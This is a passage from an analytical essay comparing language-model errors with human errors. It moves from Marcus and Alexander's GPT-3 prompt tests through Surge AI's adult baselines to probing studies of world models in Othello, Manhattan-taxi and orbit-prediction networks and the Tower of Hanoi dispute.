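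The ranking also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, "depending on how strict you want to be". The 63% figure fits the strict count. On the lenient count, GPT-3 scores 11½ out of fifteen, or 77%, and beats the child. The two doubtful answers were that a foot will "tend to bleed" after someone drops an anvil on it, and that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Alexander was also generous in giving full marks to an answer in which someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent German but isn't a native speaker.

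Even a large and carefully marked version of this test would not have shown whether the child and GPT-3 made the same kinds of mistakes. All fifteen prompts were ones that an earlier model had failed, and some require knowledge that a five-year-old has had no chance to learn, such as what language people speak on Mykonos. She could have missed that question because she had never heard of the island, and GPT-3 could have missed the one about the keys for a different reason. Alexander reported only the totals, so nobody can compare the child's errors with GPT-3's.

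### Adults finish Marcus's sentences

In June 2022 Surge AI, a company that recruits people to judge and label data for AI developers, tried five of the prompts that Marcus had marked as failures on adults. The company says it gave each prompt to fifteen workers. Like GPT-3, they were shown the unfinished text and could continue it however they liked. The company published fifteen answers for the lawyer prompt, five for each home-town prompt and ten for the keys prompt, and it didn't explain the difference. The counts below come from the published answers.

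| Prompt, in brief | An answer that counted against the model | What the workers wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean bathing suit, and decides to wear... | The bathing suit, to court (GPT-3, 2020) | Five go to court in the bathing suit, eight find trousers or a suit, and two save the bathing suit for swimming |
| The speaker grew up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton and speaks fluent... | Creole, English and Spanish (GPT-2) | Eight name the expected language, two name a local New Jersey way of talking, and five name something else |
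| The speaker left their keys in a pub and went home. The keys are now... | In the speaker's purse (GPT-3, 2022) | Six leave the keys at the pub or simply lost, and four have them somewhere else |

Surge AI declared GPT-3 the winner on every prompt. It had an interest in the subject, since it sells human evaluation to companies that build language models, and its article ends by inviting readers to commission a study. Because it printed the answers, readers can check the counts. (Its own figures differ slightly, with six lawyers in the bathing suit, seven in trousers, and half of the workers moving the keys.) The choice of prompts is more suspect, because all five leave the writer free to take the story somewhere unexpected. Surge didn't use the prompts about the trophies or the dry cleaner's, on which fifteen adults would presumably have agreed.

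In the workers' answers, one lawyer wears the bathing suit to keep the jury's mind off the evidence, another expects to end up on a celebrity gossip site, and a third, whose client is guilty anyway, hopes the judge won't hold the lawyer in contempt. These workers know how a court would react, and their jokes depend on it. In GPT-3's 2020 answer, the bailiff shows the lawyer to the courtroom as if nothing were wrong. Its answer at the other setting that Marcus and Davis tried was that the suit was clean and stylish and "your only other option". Whether the workers made the same mistake depends on what counts as the mistake. A third of them also chose the bathing suit, though with fifteen people the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, but hardly any of them failed to understand how courts work. The 2022 model's answer was closer to the workers' than the 2020 model's, because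 it said that the outfit wouldn't normally be proper and suggested an apology.

The answers about the keys differ in a similar way. Workers who said the keys had been moved generally explained how. In their answers, a brother picked them up, a drunken soldier pocketed them, or a member of staff with a grudge threw them into the sea. One worker gave almost the same answer as GPT-3, that the speaker now has the keys, but added that the speaker had gone back for them. GPT-3's answer placed them in the purse without a return trip, with the comment that people often forget their keys in bars.

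So the experiment is better evidence against Marcus's marking than for GPT-3's understanding. When a third or more of adults give the "wrong" continuation, the same answer from a model is very little evidence about whether it understands. The same is true of the trick questions in Alexander's dialogue between God and Iblis. Alexander had made a similar complaint about the Trenton sentence. He argued that people who grew up there don't usually tell other Americans that they speak fluent English, so a speaker who boasts of being fluent probably means another language. One of the five workers answered Spanish. When Alexander rewrote the sentence to ask for a person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

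A direct question is a better test than a free continuation, which can't distinguish a joke from a blunder because both may begin with the same words. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reran Marcus's GPT-2 examples as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as a very smart man who answers clearly even when the questions are silly. Asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, "Hawking" replied, "Two, of course." GPT-3 handled all the examples well in this form. The prompt does give the model some help by indicating what kind of answer the questioner wants, but psychologists give people the same sort of help when they read out the instructions for a test.

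### How the lists of failures came about

The workers and the child both answered questions from lists of failures, and the way people compiled and reused those lists biased the results on both sides. In 2020, Marcus and Davis dropped prompts that the GPT-3-powered game handled well and kept no record of how many. The 80 or so that remained might be the hardest of 100 or of 1,000, and GPT-3's ability at everyday questions would be very different in each case. Critics soon added that if the game had behaved exactly like GPT-3, the published list would have contained only failures.

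Nobody measured how people would score on the list under the same marking. In one prompt, a customer whose waiter has forgotten the spoon tries to drink cold soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt was unrealistic too. Eight of the 70 failures come from four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon while people on Earth see an eclipse. During a solar eclipse she would see the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth, and from the far side of the Moon she would never see the Earth at all. GPT-3 got all of these wrong, but plenty of adults would too. The prompt about a party where several guests leave is a much better test, because almost any adult can say who is left. In 2020 GPT-3 omitted a guest called George at both settings.

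Alexander's retest had the opposite bias, because he tried only prompts that an earlier model had failed. A model that answers each question correctly half the time, at random, would fail about 50 of 100 prompts. If a tester reran only those 50, the model would get about 25 right and seem to have improved from 0% to 50% without having changed. If the tester also reran the 50 successes, about 25 of them would become failures, and the total score would stay at about 50.

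The 2020 record allows a check on how much this matters for GPT-3, because Marcus and Davis ran 75 of their prompts at both settings, the most likely continuation and the one with randomness. Counting up their marks gives this table:

| Most likely continuation | Success with randomness | Flawed with randomness | Failure with randomness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 18 | 9 | 18 | 45 |
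| Flawed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Failure | 4 | 1 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 41 | 75 |

GPT-3 succeeded on 60% of the prompts without added randomness and on 31% with it. Of the 41 prompts it failed with randomness, it got 18 (44%) right without it. Of the 26 it failed without randomness, it got 4 (15%) right with it. Someone who retested only the failures could therefore have reported that GPT-3 had corrected 15% or 44% of its mistakes, depending on which setting came first, even though the model had not changed. Alexander's score of 4½ out of six (75%) is higher than either figure, so something had probably improved, but six prompts are very few.

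The table also changes the meaning of Davis and Marcus's 2022 rerun. Their starting figure of 45% combines both 2020 settings, whereas their 50% comes from a random run alone, with the main setting that controls randomness at the same value as in the 2020 random run. Compared with that earlier run, the score rose from 31% to 50%, about two and a half standard errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the lists of prompts differ slightly and the newer model varied much less at that setting. Still, it suggests that Alexander was right about the improvement, and that the tally Davis and Marcus used against him understated it.

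Davis was also open about selection in his later tests. In his list *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, mostly from May and June 2022, he describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He had left out about ten correct answers to a story about two children who see a cat. He also noted that some replies to his questions about dead cows were correct or acceptable. GPT-3 therefore kept track of the cow some of the time, and the reply that there would be a living cow in nine months was one of several.

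### Testing people and models under the same conditions

Psychologists and AI researchers have since run more careful comparisons. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) studied a weakness that psychologists had documented in people for decades. People reason more accurately when the subject matter supports the logic than when it doesn't. The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models would not have seen them in training, and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

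In the easiest task, people and models had to choose what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. The correct answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, is false in the real world, but both nearly always chose it, and the subject matter made little difference.

Judging whether an argument is valid was harder. Told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many people conclude that some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", the logic is the same, but people are much less likely to accept the conclusion that some students are professors. People and all five models did better when their beliefs agreed with the logic, and both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

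The third task was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The cards on the table show D, F, 3 and 7, and the player must choose which ones to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People tend to pick the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break it. They do much better when each card stands for a drinker, the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

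Lampinen and colleagues had everyone choose two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Their human participants did no better than chance overall, but those who took longest did better, mainly on the realistic rules. The models generally did better than the people, and realistic rules helped them more. The benefit of realistic rules was clear in people and in three of the models, and borderline in the other two.

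The researchers also found that, within each type of problem, the ones people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models. The test statistic was 4.98 with 345 degrees of freedom for the arguments about students and the like, and 3.49 with 832 for the puddles. Both are very unlikely to arise by chance, but the relationship was weak. A statistic *t* with *d* degrees of freedom corresponds to a partial correlation of *t*/√(*t*² + *d*), which gives about 0.26 and 0.12. On the arguments, the human results would account for about 7% of the remaining variation in the models' accuracy. The true relationship may be stronger, because the estimate is noisy with only a handful of answers per problem.

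This is good evidence for Alexander that some of the models' errors are humanlike in the strict sense. It also gives some support to his view of how minds develop. Psychologists had often proposed a special mechanism for each of these effects in people, but the study suggests that several could arise from general learning on ordinary text.

But these aren't the errors that Marcus complained about. A person who rejects the argument about professors has let what she knows about students override the logic. GPT-3 made the opposite mistake about the dry cleaner's and the courtroom, giving answers that knowledge of the world should have ruled out. The study shows that the models' answers depend on what is usually true. A world model would explain that, but word statistics might too, since believable conclusions resemble sentences that are common in the training text.

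Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) tested successive OpenAI models for this sort of error in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*. Some of their questions contained false names, like the one about Moses and the ark. Others resembled the puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The smallest models mostly made mistakes that people don't make. Larger models gave the tempting answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

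The humanlike errors were therefore a stage that the models passed through. A solver has to know something to fall into the trap, since the answer "ten cents" comes from subtracting a dollar from $1.10, and the smallest models couldn't reliably get that far. A child's "breaked" is also a mistake that requires some learning first. By 2023 the models had stopped making the usual human mistakes on these puzzles, while people still made them. Alexander's comparison assumes that the models' errors look like ours, but after ChatGPT this became less true of the errors that psychologists know best.

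### The same instructions for everyone

A comparison can also mislead if people and models are tested under different conditions. English allows one clause inside another, as in "The dogs that the farmer whom the neighbours envy feeds are loud." To get the verbs right, a reader has to match "feeds" to the farmer and "are" to the dogs. Earlier researchers had found that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people, which seemed to show that the models hadn't learned the structure of the grammar.

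Andrew Lampinen, in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), pointed out that the people in those studies had received instructions and practice before the test, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt, containing much less material than the people's training, they did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have been guessing on the hardest sentences at first.

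A human baseline is the score of people given the same task in the same form as the machine. Lampinen's study shows how much the form can matter. Someone who relied only on the earlier result would have mistaken an effect of the procedure for a deficit in the models. The 2022 tests did not all give people and GPT-3 the task in the same form. Surge AI's workers saw the same unfinished text as GPT-3. The five-year-old presumably knew that an adult was asking her questions and expected sensible answers, but most of GPT-3's prompts included no such hint.

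### Errors that follow the frequency of text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for errors that people wouldn't be expected to make. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes care but no judgement. GPT-4 was much better at recovering the message when it was an ordinary sentence than when it was an improbable string of words. It also did better when the cipher moved letters by thirteen places than when it used rarer shifts. People have long used the thirteen-place shift on the internet to hide spoilers and punchlines.

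A year later the same team tested o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which was further trained to work through problems step by step. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of a list of words. But it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text, and it needed fewer steps when the text was likely.

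This looks like a different pattern of errors from ours, since someone who can count back thirteen letters can also count back twelve. Frequency affects people's errors too. Marcus traced "breaked" to how seldom a child hears "broke". But when memory fails, the child falls back on a rule, whereas GPT-4 tended to drift towards more familiar text. That fits Marcus's description of a system that relies on resemblance to past examples. The results for o1 suggest that further training weakens this tendency without removing it.

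### Newer models and jagged abilities

Language models soon stopped having much trouble with the prompts from 2020. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4 on the fifteen prompts that Alexander had used and judged every answer correct. GPT-4 was first asked for short answers of up to 50 words, which told it that it was doing an exercise. The test was also small enough that a model that fails 18% of similar questions would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

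Some readers of the post suspected that the prompts were in GPT-4's training data. Another reader replied that articles about these prompts mostly printed GPT-3's bad answers, so a system that only copied text would have repeated the mistakes. That is a fair point, but some blog posts had printed good answers too, and OpenAI could have deliberately added corrections. One reader changed a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 still answered well. In his comments on GPT-4, Marcus objected that OpenAI had disclosed so little about the training that nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. There doesn't seem to be a careful published rerun on the models of 2026, and a perfect score would now prove little because the prompts and their correct answers have been on the web for years.

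The same discussion includes a mistake that almost no attentive adult would make. A user asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word in the sentence containing the request. The third word was "the", but GPT-4 said it was "third". One person in the discussion admitted he hadn't noticed the error. A language model receives text in chunks rather than letter by letter, which explains many of its spelling mistakes. Some readers thought this was the cause, but another doubted it because spaces clearly separate the words. If the chunks caused the error, it would be as unhumanlike as any in Marcus's collection and would not be evidence about whether the model can represent a courtroom.

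Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that language models still make unhumanlike errors even as they improve. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she calls systems "jagged" when they do excellently on some problems and fail on others that look similar. She asks why a system that surpasses people at advanced mathematics sometimes fails at elementary-school problems, and why it may answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with another that a person would find equivalent. She concludes that if these systems have world models at all, "those internal models are not like ours".

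One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but a solver who subtracts the five gets 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details.

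Mitchell gives no results for people on the same sums, and people might well do worse too. Around 1980, French researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36. They had learned that school sums use every number given, and a model trained on schoolbook problems might learn the same habit. The kiwi result is strong evidence that the models weren't reliable, but without a human baseline it is weaker evidence that their errors were unlike ours. The companies have since replaced most of the models the Apple researchers tested.

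Changes of wording need the same check, because people are also sensitive to how a problem is presented. The Wason puzzle becomes much easier when the cards stand for drinkers, and children who fail Piaget's test often pass it when a teddy bear moves the counters. A model's sensitivity would be unhumanlike if it responded to changes that make no difference to people, and finding out requires giving both versions to both groups. People and models were at least given the same questions in SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. When it was introduced in 2024, a small group of people with no special training beat the best models of the day. Later models have come much closer. Total scores still can't show whether the remaining errors fall on the questions that people miss. That would require measuring whether the two groups' errors overlap more than their scores alone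 would produce.

Mitchell makes another claim that researchers could test in this way. She writes that skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but not in AI systems. A teacher can safely assume that a pupil who solves quadratic equations can also count the words in a sentence. GPT-4 could solve the equations but couldn't reliably count the words. This difference is in the overall pattern of errors, so it would remain even if people also made every kind of mistake that a model made.

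## Whether failures show that a world model is missing

Comparing errors can show that a model and a person go wrong in different places, but it doesn't examine the inside of the model, which is what Marcus's diagnosis is about. When GPT-3 lost track of the clothes at the dry cleaner's, he concluded that it had no representation of where they were. Researchers can test that kind of conclusion by training a small network on a world simple enough to describe completely, such as a board game or a street plan, and then searching the network's internal activity for a representation of that world.

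### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc turns over any enemy discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares, without the rules or any indication that there was a board.

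On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal about one time in 10,000. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that avoided one of the four opening moves made an illegal prediction two times in 10,000.

A list of moves doesn't state what is on each square, since a disc may change colour several times. To find out whether the network kept track, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program, to read from the numbers inside the network whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

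A probe can pick up information that a network carries but never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. The predictions changed to match the edited board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions judged against the same board. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

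Marcus accepted this study as a solid attempt to find an implicit world model. It shows that a network trained only to predict sequences can acquire one. How good such a model is, and whether language models have anything similar, are separate questions.

Later work on the same network gave mixed evidence. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe, because simple linear ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe works if it is trained to identify the discs of the player about to move instead of black and white discs. A probe that finds nothing may therefore be testing for the wrong description of the board. However, a 2024 analysis cited in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the network's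 world model was fragmented, more like a collection of local rules of thumb than a single picture of the board.

### The taxi network's streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that the usual tests are too easy. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and may use any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it has no information about the board.

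For the main experiment, the researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-west, north-east. Some neural networks trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random variation added to mimic traffic, and some on random walks. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a possible route to the destination.

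| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on varied shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe names the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, detour probability 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
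| Valid rides, detour probability 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid rides, detour probability 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The training data for shortest routes contain about 38 turns per ride, so a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn would put at least one in roughly a third of rides. Valid rides also fell by about a third. By this estimate, a single forced detour was enough to make nearly any ride invalid.

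Vafa and colleagues also drew the street plan that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their method used the real map wherever it could, but it still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes as often as the network erred. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to Manhattan's, so they concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

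Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and found a very accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they replaced the network's record of its position with that of another intersection, it usually made the turn that would have been right from there. To test whether it also represented the streets, they supplied an intersection and a turn and measured which intersection became more active. The correct intersection's activity increased most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

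The failures arose when the network lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal space. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can overpower it. Training almost never included this situation. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal at the right one. In their version of the map-drawing test, such errors accounted for nearly all the illegal moves, which occurred in 8.5% of rides.

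Beckmann and colleagues also found a flaw in the test of whether the network treats two routes to the same place the same way. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had the right final intersection for both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. Failures became more common as they moved the destination further away, so the test partly measured the difficulty of long rides. Their account may also explain why a map drawn from routes with random errors was better than one drawn from the network's routes, because a network that loses its place makes errors that depend on position.

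This is a clear counterexample to the inference that a model has no map because it failed. But the same method found only weak maps in the networks trained on shortest routes. It reached 90% accuracy on only 13% of intersections for the network trained on plain shortest routes and 17% for the one trained on varied routes. Those networks did have something like a compass pointing to the destination, which may be enough for an ordinary ride but doesn't show which streets connect. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the right intersection in these networks nine times in ten, so whether they appear to have a map depends partly on the probe. Marcus's diagnosis looks roughly right for the networks that broke down after a detour or two.

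The training data seem to matter a lot. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on random games handled detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random games include odd positions that experts avoid. Ordinary writing may be closer to the expert games, since people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that their clothes are still where they left them.

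### Good orbits, bad gravity

In the taxi experiments, the networks sometimes failed at the task itself. By contrast, the network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law of gravity is a simple function of the masses and the distance between them.

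The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance at all. When the program was run on the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time. This suggests the network had learned to continue orbits without using the quantities that explain them.

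Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can detect only the world model they have in mind. Johannes Kepler, who predicted orbits from ellipses decades before Newton, would have failed a test on forces, but he had a model of where planets go. The network did worse than Kepler in one respect, because its implied law changed from sample to sample.

The same study found that Othello networks, when trained to draw the board, often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks group boards by their legal moves instead of tracking the true board. The taxi network also groups intersections by the turns they allow, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this protects it because confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm. So grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a full map.

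The researchers also tested three 2025 reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the orbits. Each model received a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The answers were mostly poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and included no human participants. A physics student who didn't guess that the outcomes were forces might do badly too.

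### Reno and the curved tube

Psychologists have also tested people's world models with questions that someone with a coherent model could answer easily. In 1978 Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego which direction Reno, Nevada, was in. Most thought it was to the north-east, but it is to the north-west. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people remember that Nevada is east of California and work out the positions of its cities from that.

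Such shortcuts can produce maps as impossible as the taxi network's. In 1983 the psychologists Moar and Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which certain streets met. Their answers were biased towards right angles, so the estimated angles of a triangle formed by three streets added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map.

Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green (1980) showed university students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat and asked how a ball would travel after shooting out of the end. Many drew a path that kept curving, but the ball goes straight. Later researchers found that people do much better when the question is about water leaving a curved garden hose. Like the orbit network, people apply different laws to cases that follow the same one.

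Alexander's view that people's world models are only approximations therefore has good support. Nobody has used the same method to draw a map from people's directions, so it is hard to measure whether their models are as incoherent as the networks'. The networks also had a harder task than a driver, who sees street signs. A person who had to recite thirty turns from memory, without seeing the streets, would probably also invent some impossible ones.

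The effects on action are easier to compare. Someone who thinks Reno is north-east of San Diego still gets there, because road signs and maps correct her on the way, and people who draw the curved path can still catch a ball. These errors show up mostly when people are asked for an explicit judgement. The orbit network is similar, since it went wrong only when asked about forces. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes are different, because they usually failed after one forced wrong turn, whereas a human driver usually finds another way. The random-walk network is more like a driver who knows the map well but isn't sure which corner she has reached.

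### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 a similar dispute broke out over models that people actually use. Apple researchers, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise in steps without changing the rules. They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
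- **Checker jumping.** Red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping, without moving backwards.
- **River crossing.** Actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless her own is there.
- **Blocks world.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 25 times on each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which takes 255. Beyond a certain size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers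 to general reasoning.

The main objection in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, is that the experiment treated a limit on output length as a failure of reasoning. The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and Claude's output was limited to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full solution with 13 disks (8,191 moves) wouldn't fit. The objection holds for towers of that size, but by the same estimate eight disks need only about 2,500 tokens.

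The other objection is that some river-crossing puzzles in the Apple tests had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat for three, so failing those puzzles doesn't count against a model. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, and it typically went wrong after about four.

A third explanation, which doesn't require the tests to be flawed, is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly and makes each move correctly 99.7% of the time. It completes 31 moves without error 91% of the time, 255 moves 46% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 5% of the time. Accuracy collapses even though the solver's knowledge never changes. This would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since they would already have known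 it. The explanation fits other results less well. Claude got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate should produce the first error at about the same point in both. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models did worst on river crossing because larger versions are rare on the web, which is close to what Marcus means by pattern matching.

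When defenders said that people fail at the Tower of Hanoi too, Marcus replied that this is why we invented computers. In the Communications of the ACM version of his article on the Apple paper, he wrote that nobody will solve physics with systems that can't play "Tower of Hanoi on a tower of 8 pegs". The puzzle has three pegs, and he meant eight disks. Readers wouldn't conclude from this slip that he doesn't understand the puzzle, because he explains it correctly elsewhere.

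Marcus's demand for reliable machines doesn't support his diagnosis that they lack a world model. A person who goes wrong at the 140th move of the Tower of Hanoi usually knows the rules. She can solve a tower of three disks, explain why a move is illegal and correct herself when somebody points out the mistake. She fails because she has trouble keeping track of a long sequence. Apple's results alone can't show whether the models failed for the same reason or because they had no internal model of the pegs, and the companies have since replaced the models tested.

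### Marcus's essay on world models and the best reply to it

In his June 2025 essay on generative AI's failure to build robust models of the world, Marcus based his argument on chess as well as on the design of language models. Language models are trained on the rules of chess and the records of a huge number of games, and they can recite the rules, but they still make illegal moves. Marcus takes this to show that a model can recite the rules without having a representation of the board that obeys them.

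Chess is a better example than the bathing suit, because the rules define what counts as an error and a player has no reason to joke. People also make illegal moves now and then, especially when playing without a board. More importantly, an illegal move doesn't show that a network lacks a model of the board, because networks trained only on chess records do seem to have one. According to the review in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, researchers have used probes and outputs from these networks to argue that their world models are consistent with the real game.

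The strongest reply to Marcus comes from the taxi network, although Beckmann and colleagues weren't answering him. Its failures looked just like those he describes, with impossible streets and a breakdown under detours. They were usually explained by the lack of a coherent map, but the network had one. Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers ask how well a system does several separate things, such as representing the streets, tracking its position and heading for the destination, instead of whether it has a world model.

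Marcus can still defend much of his claim. He asked for models that are stable and that a system can update reliably, and the taxi network's record of its own position was neither stable nor reliably updated once a ride became long and unfamiliar. The 2026 result is therefore weaker evidence against the claim in his title, which specifies "robust" models, than against his statement that language models lack world models. He can also point out that a street plan with 4,580 intersections is a tiny closed world, and that the network trained on nothing else. A language model also has to deal with dry cleaners, courtrooms and cows, and nobody has a complete description of those to check it against.

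Probes of full language models are harder to interpret for this reason. Researchers have often decoded facts about the real world, such as where places are and when things happened, from a model's internal activity and taken this as a sign of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compared such results with a simple baseline built from which words appear together in text. The language models did better than the baseline, but their advantage might still come from a richer record of word associations. In one comparison, an item's group alone predicted nearly all of the variation. The paper concludes only that these probes can't settle whether language models have world models.

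### What a probe adds

By itself, a failure shows that something went wrong between the question and the answer. In a taxi ride, the network might make an illegal turn because it has the wrong streets, loses its place, misjudges which turns are legal or heads in the wrong direction. Marcus infers from the illegal turn that the streets are wrong, without ruling out the other causes. The failure does make a good map less likely, and failing after nearly every detour is stronger evidence of a bad map than failing only on the hardest rides. In Manhattan, the network that failed after nearly every detour did have the worse map, but nobody could have been sure of that from the failures alone.

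Researchers can locate a fault by combining a probe with an edit. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the network's record of its correct position during rides with detours, the share of successful rides rose from 63% to 72%. So the map was usable, and the network failed partly because it lost track of its position. Most of the failed rides still failed, however.

A search that finds no map is weaker evidence, because it may have used the wrong description, as the early linear probes of the Othello network did. It becomes fairly convincing when the same method finds a clear map in a similar network and the system also fails in the way we would expect if it had no map. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes meet both conditions. The orbit network shows that success needs the same check, since its predictions were nearly perfect but did not reveal how it would handle forces.

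Nobody had evidence of this kind in June 2022. Marcus and Davis had only the text that GPT-3 produced, and OpenAI had not released the network's parameters. To learn why GPT-3 lost track of the clothes, somebody would have needed to look for a record of their location in its internal activity while it read the story, change that record from the dry cleaner's to the wardrobe, and see whether the answer changed to match.

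## What standard of error would be fair

Few people can edit a model's internal record of where the clothes are, so most judgements about understanding still rest on the model's answers. Researchers who compare different kinds of minds have worked out rules for judging by answers, and by those rules both Alexander and Marcus compared people and machines badly.

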